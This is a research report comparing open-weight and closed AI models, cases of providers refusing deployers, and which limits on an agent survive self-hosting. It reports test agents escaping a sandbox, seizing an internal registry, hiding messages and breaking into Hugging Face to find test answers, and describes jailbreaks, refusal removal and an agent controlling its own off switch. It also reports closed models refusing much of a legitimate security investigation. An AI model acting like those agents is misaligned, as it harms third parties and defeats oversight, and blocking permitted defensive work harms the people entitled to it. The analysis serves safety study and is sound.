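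The lag grew from four months to about seven when the tasks got longer. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell why the models stalled. If GLM-5.2 lost track of a long plan, an agent that sells mugs would probably have the same trouble, but the result means little for that agent if the model lacked the technical skill for the next step.

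In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks and made it somewhat worse at other tasks as a result. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the government tests gave the suspicion some support.

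*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a multi-step attack called "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. An attacker who can easily try again may need only one success, but a shop owner whose agent runs the business can't repeat a month and keep the best result. For that kind of agent, the difference between one in ten and seven in ten matters more than the difference in average steps.

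The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches towards a working attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3's score came entirely from earlier stages. It reached the final stage on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

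The institutes called these results preliminary and didn't estimate the lag in months. They tested the US models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers of closed providers can't turn those safeguards off, so a deployer who wanted to do this kind of work would lose less in practice by switching to an open-weight model than the scores suggest.

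Newer open models have not closed the gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry placed GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. A model that far behind can still be very capable. Epoch AI reported the same month that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

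### Office work, software and research

Other kinds of agent work have had less independent testing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, combined four benchmarks covering work in a computer terminal, web research, banking tasks and software engineering to measure how long open developers took to overtake a particular closed model. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Overtaking a closed model took 8.5 months in the previous generation, which competed mainly on reasoning.

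By August, Kimi K3 was ahead of Claude Fable 5 on this combined score, but SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to the software that Anthropic has built around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones. A deployer that Anthropic refuses to serve can keep its own agent software but loses access to Anthropic's hosted products.

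The gap varies with the job, according to Mozilla's summary for September, which relies mostly on results from the companies that make the models. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a terminal, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. On a test in which experts grade professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which on the usual scale means a grader would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The widest gap was in finding several scattered facts in a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. That skill matters for an agent that runs indefinitely, because its records of earlier orders, prices and promises keep growing.

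Tax work is perhaps closer to what the shop's agent would do. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for tax agents, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, almost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's 22% and better than Claude Sonnet 5's 16.9%. The other two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 13.4% and 6.9%. The gaps between the open models were much larger than the gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so a deployer who picks the wrong open model can end up further behind than the average lag suggests. All these scores are low enough that a shop owner would be unwise to leave the tax return to any of these models.

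### Token limits, effort and unreleased models

Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and the choice of limit can affect the result more than months of progress. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured how long a cyber task models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it retry the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Models were improving fast enough to double the length of these tasks every 5.7 months, so the larger limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress.

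AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. When it checked again with 50 million, the open models still matched the same closed ones, which makes the four-month figure more trustworthy. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a budget of one million tokens, weighted by type, on PortBench and the cyber test. Equal token limits are fair for comparing models, but hosted open models often cost less per run, so a deployer could spend the savings on longer runs or repeated attempts. This helps most where software can check the answer, such as whether a program works, and much less where someone has to judge it, such as whether a deal with a supplier was a good one.

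Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best out of a model, has a similar effect. A model may do better with different instructions, tools or ways of storing notes. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A deployer who depends on one model for months has more reason to make that effort.

Developers also have closed models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they put the delay before the related Fable came out at 114 days, even if training ended as early as mid-February. Open models therefore lag behind the closed labs' private models by more than any of the published figures, perhaps by several months more. This extra lag matters for predicting how soon a dangerous ability will spread,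 but it matters less for the shop owner, who could not have used an unreleased model even with a provider's approval.

### From months to task length

A lag measured in months doesn't show which jobs an agent would fail to finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do on their own, uses a more concrete measure, the *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve of its chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a human expert ten hours, though the model doesn't necessarily work for that long itself.

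*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If open models follow the same path with a lag, their horizons are shorter by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time). For a four-month lag, that factor is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, which would reduce 27 hours to about 12.5.

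The table applies this to several of the lags above. Its horizons are illustrative rather than measured, because those lags come from other tests. The last column uses the longer doubling time of 5.5 months that Mozilla fitted to METR's earlier data on closed models.

| Lag | An estimate of about this size | Tasks shorter by | Horizon, if doubling takes 3.6 months | Horizon, if doubling takes 5.5 months |
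|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 | 1.8 times | 15.2 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours | 16.3 hours |
| 6 months | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours | 12.7 hours |
| 7 months | AISI, simulated network | 3.8 times | 7.0 hours | 11.2 hours |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.7 times | 5.8 hours | 9.9 hours |

(The third column assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months.)

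There are fewer measurements of open models' time horizons, and most are older. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as good at working alone as the best models of late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February, so it was more than eight months behind. In cybersecurity, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* put GLM-5, from February 2026, 5.7 months behind. The study's doubling time for horizons was also 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon should have been about half the 3.1 or 3.2 hours of the best closed models.

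In September 2026, Mozilla estimated from METR's data a shorter lag of 4.4 months, with horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for public models is 3.6 months, slightly shorter than Mozilla's for open ones, which removes most of the reason to expect open models to catch up. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

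Long horizons are hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long a person would need for them. METR has since added longer tasks, but the old interval is wide enough to contain every horizon in the table.

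The tasks are also tidier than most real work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons projected from METR's measurements are 33 to 41 times longer than the tasks models complete in practice with 80% success. If so, neither closed nor open models could come close to the hours in the table on a typical job. The ratio of closed to open models' horizons might change less, since messy work lowers both. But open models have tended to do worse on unfamiliar tests, so the ratio could just as well be larger.

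The profit-seeking shop agent's goal has no end, so it has no task length. But the agent's work is made up of jobs that do have one, such as finding a new supplier, rebuilding the website or entering another country's market. On the illustrative figures for a four-month lag, an open model would have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes an expert a day and a half, and the best closed model would have the same chance on a job that takes more than three working days. Most of a small shop's jobs take less time than either of these.

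If the lag stays at four months and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the difference in hours would grow. Within four months, the open model's horizon would rise from 12.5 to 25 hours and the best closed model's from 27 to 54. The open model could then handle tasks nearly as long as those the best closed model can handle today.

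## What have deployers done when a provider refused them or cut them off?

Few refused deployers have made their cases public. Of those that have, some changed their product to keep the provider, some went to another closed provider, and two took their product down. Of the deployers in the six cases below, only Hugging Face clearly finished its work on an open-weight model that it ran itself. It did so in July 2026, after Anthropic's models had refused much of the work of investigating a break-in.

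### AI Dungeon, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. Latitude, its maker, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. In spring 2021, according to a WIRED article in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were getting the game to write stories that sexualised children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed the stories itself and approached OpenAI.

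OpenAI then prohibited such content. Latitude agreed with the rule, but enforcing it was harder. Latitude had to either write its own filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked subjects common in adventure games, such as sex and fantasy violence. Latitude had no other supplier of language models and thought OpenAI might shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter.

The filter stopped many harmless stories, and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude's staff also read players' private stories until August 2021. Utah Business described the players as "up in arms." Some of the offending text hadn't come from the players. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude later found that OpenAI's original model contained such material too.

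Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes Latitude's announcement of a compromise the two companies reached in August. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to its own models so the player could carry on. The filter still applied to OpenAI's model, but it no longer determined what the game could generate.

Latitude later moved much of its work to AI21 Labs, another company that sold access to its models. Plushcap's (2022) summary of an AI21 case study attributes the move to OpenAI's creative restrictions and the cost of running the game at scale. AI21 reported that its model wrote better than smaller ones such as GPT-J, an open-weight model. AI21 was advertising its own product, but Latitude did choose to pay for a closed model when it could have had an open one for the cost of running it. According to AI Dungeon's *Product Updates*,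 the game's default model for new subscribers later changed from one of AI21's to ChatGPT. Latitude had gone back to OpenAI, though it says the game no longer depends on a single provider.

Some players also left for NovelAI, a rival service built on open-weight models, or KoboldAI, an open-source program they could run on their own computers. Latitude therefore lost customers by enforcing OpenAI's rules, and those customers ended up with models that OpenAI could not filter.

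### Project December, 2021

In the same year, OpenAI cut off Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer who had built a chatbot called Samantha on GPT-3. His website, Project December, let people create their own versions, and one man made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that a newspaper article about this man brought the site many new users, and that Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Days after the newspaper article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could train the chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual.

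OpenAI offered to keep serving Rohrer if he restricted the project and added an automated monitoring tool. He refused because he considered a conversation with a chatbot about as private as a conversation can be. When OpenAI began to withdraw GPT-3, his chatbot, Samantha, had to run on weaker, less convincing models, and Rohrer eventually shut it down.

Rohrer could have avoided the monitoring he objected to by running an open-weight model himself, but his users would have noticed the drop in quality at once. People came to Project December for a chatbot that sounded like a particular person, so a loss of quality that might have been acceptable in an ordinary customer-service chatbot was enough to make this one pointless.

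### Dean.Bot, 2024

In January 2024 We Deserve Better, a political group supporting Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for US president, launched a chatbot that imitated his voice. The group had hired a start-up called Delphi to build it on OpenAI's technology. The website told visitors they were talking to an AI tool, but OpenAI suspended Delphi's account because its policies prohibited political campaigning and impersonating a person without consent. Spectrum News NY1 (2024) called this the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign.

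The group had tried to replace the model before the suspension. When The Washington Post asked about OpenAI's rules, Matt Krisiloff, one of the group's founders, asked Delphi to remove ChatGPT from the bot and use open-source technology. According to Krisiloff, the new bot stayed online until late Friday 19 January, when Delphi disabled it in response to OpenAI's suspension. Delphi then apologised to OpenAI and the group, and changed its terms to prohibit all political use.

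The replacement seems to have worked well enough to stay online, and OpenAI had no technical means of stopping it. But OpenAI could still put pressure on Delphi, which presumably needed OpenAI's models for its other customers. A political group that had built the bot itself would have had less to lose. If a contractor ran the profit-seeking agent for the owner of the online shop, a provider could put the same kind of pressure on the contractor. The contractor might drop the owner as a client to keep its account with the provider, even after moving the agent to another model.

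### OpenClaw, April 2026

OpenClaw is a free program for running a personal agent. It connects a model to tools, messaging apps and a lasting memory, so the agent can browse the web, manage a calendar and answer messages around the clock. Many users ran it on Claude through flat-fee monthly subscriptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under these subscriptions and announced that other outside agent programs would also lose coverage.

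Users kept their access to Claude and could still use it with OpenClaw by buying extra usage or connecting through the API at the normal price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Anthropic also gave subscribers a credit worth one month's fee and offered full refunds. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, explained that agents running in outside programs used far more capacity than the subscriptions were designed for.

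The Next Web estimates that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access in a full day, while the most expensive subscription cost $200 a month. An agent would have to be exceptionally busy to use that much, since at the rate in AISI's tests, $1,000 buys almost 1.2 billion tokens on Opus, 12 times the daily use assumed earlier for the shop's agent. But even the shop's agent would cost about $2,550 a month on Opus, nearly 13 times the price of that subscription. This is consistent with some users' reports that their costs had risen 10 to 50 times.

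Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source one. The new rule did favour Anthropic's product over OpenClaw, since subscriptions still covered Claude Code. But Anthropic kept selling API access for OpenClaw, and Cherny himself contributed improvements that made OpenClaw cheaper to run on Claude. Both would be unlikely if Anthropic mainly wanted to get rid of OpenClaw, so capacity is probably the better explanation for the rule.

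Users who didn't want to pay could switch to another provider or to an open model. Steinberger pointed out that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw. Hugging Face had published its guide to moving agents to open models on 27 March, a week before the change, and recommended Z.ai's GLM-5 for its results on terminal work. The guide may have come out before the change because Steinberger and an investor, Dave Morin, had persuaded Anthropic to wait a week.

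The low price of open models attracted these users. In AISI's comparison, $200 would buy about 235 million tokens on Opus and 16.8 billion on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also came out in April. A user could therefore keep an agent running all day for less than the old subscription cost, if the cheaper model was good enough. A deployer whom a provider had refused for safety reasons could use the same models, and would find the hosts and guides meant for customers seeking a lower price just as useful.

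### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

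Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A group of US organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, since Anthropic gave no date for those services.

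The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and every one could write the same demonstration. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model.

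Fable 5 came back in July with a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Deployers who waited out the suspension therefore got back a slightly less useful model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to Traefik's *What Happens If The Connection Goes Down?* (2026). Traefik, which sells software that routes requests between models, used the episode to argue that companies should be able to switch to models they run themselves. It points out that someone other than the provider can now turn off a hosted model. That risk was most obvious to customers outside the US. The piece's author, a foreign national working in Budapest, belonged to the group the order targeted.

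But the suspension gave deployers little reason to move to GLM-5.2 straight away. Fable 5 had been available to them for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. They could also switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, whereas AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with the older Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. Renting a server with eight H200s for the 19 days would have cost about $20,100 at Spheron's October price. The shop owner would have faced a much harder decision if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models or if there had been no prospect of it ending.

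### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

The attacker that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was at first unknown, but turned out to be a group of agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure the most the models could do.

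The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems based on real software flaws. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that an agent is told about a flaw and must write a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could install software packages only through an internal program, Artifactory, which fetched and stored them.

Problems with Artifactory had begun in May, during other work. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory.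 OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents used another flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store answers to the test, and they found login credentials that some of its users had accidentally made public. They used these credentials and several weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to gain control of parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, and they downloaded four private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents reached five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

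Hugging Face's security team cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test only on 20 July, after another alert. During that time the company had complete control over the models, the software around them and the machines they ran on, far more than a provider has over a customer's agent. OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That monitoring wasn't switched on for the test, and the staff who saw the earlier warnings didn't understand how serious they were.

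Each of these agents also had a finite goal, to solve a set problem in an environment with restricted permissions. OpenAI had not told any of them to gain as much access as possible. Their narrow goals didn't stop them from taking more and more control to solve their problems. Limiting an agent's goal therefore can't replace restrictions that hold when the agent tries to get around them.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

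Hugging Face detected the break-in partly with language models that sort security alerts. It then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first gave this work to leading closed models through their commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

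Hugging Face did not at first say whose models had refused its requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported from the company's later account that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused "a large part" of the work. Hugging Face was an accepted customer doing legitimate work. Anthropic's safeguards refused individual requests based on their text, but Anthropic had not closed an account or rejected an application.

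Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines partway through the investigation. According to noze, it used Nvidia's compressed version, which fits easily on a server with eight H200s. Such a server costs about $1,060 for 24 hours at Spheron's October price, so even a company without its own chips could have afforded to rent one for a short investigation. It would also have needed someone who could set up the model quickly, which was less of a problem for Hugging Face than it would be for most companies.

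Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false leads. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped decode messages the agents had disguised. noze reports that a simple search of the log had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, and that decoding the traffic revealed the rest. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, neither the log nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

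The investigation left some questions open because the agents had scattered test code that looked just like real malware. According to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the institute's article and co-authored a review of the incident, advises security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one. He doesn't count a process for requesting exceptions as a fallback.

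Hugging Face probably gave up some capability by using GLM-5.2 instead of Fable, but much less than benchmark scores would suggest, because a stronger model is of little use if it refuses the work. The company also had a commercial interest in telling the story. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's business depends on open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. Commentators such as Willison (2026) took the case as evidence that unequal access to models hurts defenders, but Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI soon admitted the company to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which gave it better access to closed models as well.

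### Why providers refused, and on what terms

In most of these cases the deployer could have kept its access, or got it back, by accepting a condition.

| Case | Main motive | What could have kept or restored access | What deployers or users turned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Safety (sexual content about children) | A stricter filter | Latitude's own models for some requests, then AI21 |
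| Project December | Safety (possible misuse of chatbots) | Restrictions and monitoring | Weaker models, then closure |
| Dean.Bot | Safety (campaigning and impersonation) | Nothing, for a campaign chatbot | Open-source technology, then closure |
| OpenClaw | Price, perhaps also commerce | Paying for the actual use | Paid Claude access, other providers or open models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Law | Nothing a customer could do | Anthropic's other models were available |
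| Hugging Face | Safety (malicious code in the text) | Possibly vetted access | GLM-5.2 on its own machines |

None of the six cases involves a provider refusing an agent because it was unbounded. AI Dungeon, Project December and Dean.Bot were not agents in the sense used here, since the model replied to messages that a person typed. Hugging Face's agents had a bounded task, which ended once they had analysed a log. The order on Fable 5 depended on who the customers were, regardless of how they used the model.

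OpenClaw comes closest, because many of its agents ran all day on tasks that never end, such as answering messages. Anthropic objected to the cost of serving these agents under a flat fee, but was willing to serve them at the API price. The shop owner could have kept the profit-seeking agent on Claude by paying more. A higher price limits how long an agent can run at a loss, but an agent that makes enough profit can cover its own costs indefinitely.

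This absence of cases matches the usage policies, which contain no rule against open-ended goals, but it is weak evidence about how often such refusals happen. Each case described here became public because a newspaper asked questions, a company made a statement or a deployer complained. A deployer of an unbounded agent who lost an account and moved to an inference host the same day would have little reason to tell anyone.

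The cases also seem to show replacements getting better, though the models had very different jobs. In 2021 Rohrer needed a chatbot that could pass for a particular person, and his substitute was too weak to keep his users. In 2026 Hugging Face needed a model that could read a log, and with experts to check the results, it completed a difficult investigation using GLM-5.2. Neither had to leave a model in charge of a business for months, as the shop owner would.

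### How many agents depend on a few closed models?

OpenClaw shows that an agent builder can be free to choose any model and still rely mostly on one company. The program works with Claude, OpenAI's and Google's models, and DeepSeek's open models. According to The Next Web, more than 135,000 OpenClaw agents were running in early April 2026. The Decoder judged that Anthropic probably handled most of their traffic, because it had the strongest models at the time and Steinberger had first built the program around Claude.

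The Decoder gave no percentage, and a few busy agents can produce more traffic than thousands of idle ones, so the number of OpenClaw agents on open-weight models could have been anywhere from a small fraction of the 135,000 to more than half. The estimate also predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and most of the effects of Anthropic's new prices. Until that April, subscribers got the strongest model at a fraction of its normal price, so they had little reason to try an open one, even though switching was easy.

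## Which limits on an agent disappear when it leaves the provider?

When a deployer moves an agent to self-hosted weights, the provider can no longer monitor the agent, filter its requests or cut it off. Limits on money, permissions and running time mostly remain, because the deployer's software, the bank and other companies enforce them. An unbounded agent has few such limits, so the provider's ability to cut it off may have been the strongest limit on it. The new model will probably also refuse fewer harmful requests, but evidence is mixed on whether it will overstep its instructions more often.

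### Six limits and who enforces them

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control they require over the environment the model runs in. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or train it to refuse harmful requests, and both measures travel with the weights, unlike filters, monitoring and account bans.

Many limits on an agent don't involve the model. The table shows what happens to six of them when a deployer moves from a closed model to self-hosted weights.

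| Limit | What survives the move | What disappears with the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the goal | The deployer's instructions | The chance that the provider notices the agent exceeding them |
| Spending | Limits set by the bank or in the deployer's software | Any cap on what the account can spend on the model |
| Running time | A stopping rule in the deployer's software | Usage limits, account bans and the retirement of old models |
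| Permissions | Access rules set by the deployer and by companies where the agent has accounts | Very little, since the deployer usually controls the tools |
| Starting copies | Rules in the deployer's software, and the cost of hardware | Usage limits and bans that cover every copy on the account |
| Off switch | The deployer's, and the cloud company's if it owns the machine | The provider's |

A model's training can support every limit in the table. A well-trained agent will usually stay within its budget, or stop when told to, even when the software would let it continue. But training only makes this likely, whereas a bank can decline a payment however the model behaves.

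Self-hosting changes the limit on an agent copying itself the most. On a closed model, an agent that starts a second agent duplicates only software and instructions. Both agents still need the provider's model, so the provider can stop them together if they share an account. A self-hosted agent that can read the weights file could copy the model as well. The copy would need hardware to run on, and the cheapest rented set-up for GLM-5.2 costs about $15,900 a month.

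However, extra agents on the same server can share one copy of the weights. On Opus, each agent that uses 100 million tokens a day adds about $85 to the daily bill, while on a rented server another agent adds nothing until the machine is full. Self-hosting therefore makes the first agent expensive but weakens the main financial reason not to start more.

### The shop's two agents after a move

Suppose the owner of the online shop moves both agents to GLM-5.2 on a rented server. The agent with 20 orders to fill keeps its $2,000 budget, its login at one supplier and its stopping rule, because the provider never enforced any of them. The new model's mistakes can waste at most $2,000.

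The profit-seeking agent has a payment card, several supplier accounts, control of the website and permission to reinvest what it earns. Its bank and suppliers can still block it, but they don't know its goal, and the cloud company will mostly care about being paid its rent. For the one-byte version of the model, the rent is at least $31,800 a month. If the agent earns more than this after its other costs, it can keep paying, and no remaining limit will stop it unless the owner or another company steps in.

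The move may also give the agent access to its own off switch. A provider's switch is on the provider's own systems, which the shop's agent can't log in to. If the owner gives the agent the password to the hosting account so it can look after its own server, the agent may also be able to rent more machines or restart itself after a shutdown. An agent that maximises profit has a reason to do so, because it earns nothing while off. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping the hosting account under a separate login and payment card, but nobody will require the owner to do this.

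### Refusals trained into open models

A deployer who downloads a model gets whatever refusals its developer trained into it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model's refusals with those of US models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the model's training intact, while the US models had their providers' safeguards switched on, as they are for ordinary customers.

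In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for cyberattack help that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) made little difference. CAISI also gave the model ten agent tasks that required it to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

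According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's result is still consistent with CAISI's if its tasks, like the exploit tasks, had no stated harmful purpose. Kimi K3 seems to have the same weakness, since UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

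Refusals that depend on someone openly stating a harmful purpose offer little protection against an unbounded agent. If the shop's agent started breaking into a competitor's customer database to raise profits, each step might look like routine technical work, and no user would have asked for anything illegal. Stricter refusals can also stop legitimate work, as happened when closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

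The shop's agent also has to withstand hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email from a supposed supplier. CAISI tested this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then searched automatically for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones. An agent that reads strangers' emails probably benefits more from this resistance than from refusals on biology.

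Developers outside China also release open-weight models with weaker safeguards. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with its closed GPT-5.2 in the same agent software and found the open model substantially less safe. OpenAI trained both, so the gap can't come from a difference between companies. However, gpt-oss-120b is older and fairly small, which may explain part of the gap.

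Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. To estimate how much this matters, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied a model's accuracy on a test of related knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it would answer. They did this before and after removing the refusals, and called the difference the *safety gap*. A hypothetical model that scores 40% on the knowledge test and answers 5% of dangerous requests has a product of 2%. If it answers 95% of them without its refusals, the product rises to 38%, a gap of 36 points. For a model that scores 80%, the same change produces a gap of 72 points.

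In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which include models of up to 405 billion parameters, the gap did grow with size. Both families are old, but the same reasoning should apply to newer models, because refusals block more when a model knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues also point to earlier research in which developers accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it with harmless data. An owner who adapts GLM-5.2 to the mug trade could remove some of its refusals without meaning to or noticing.

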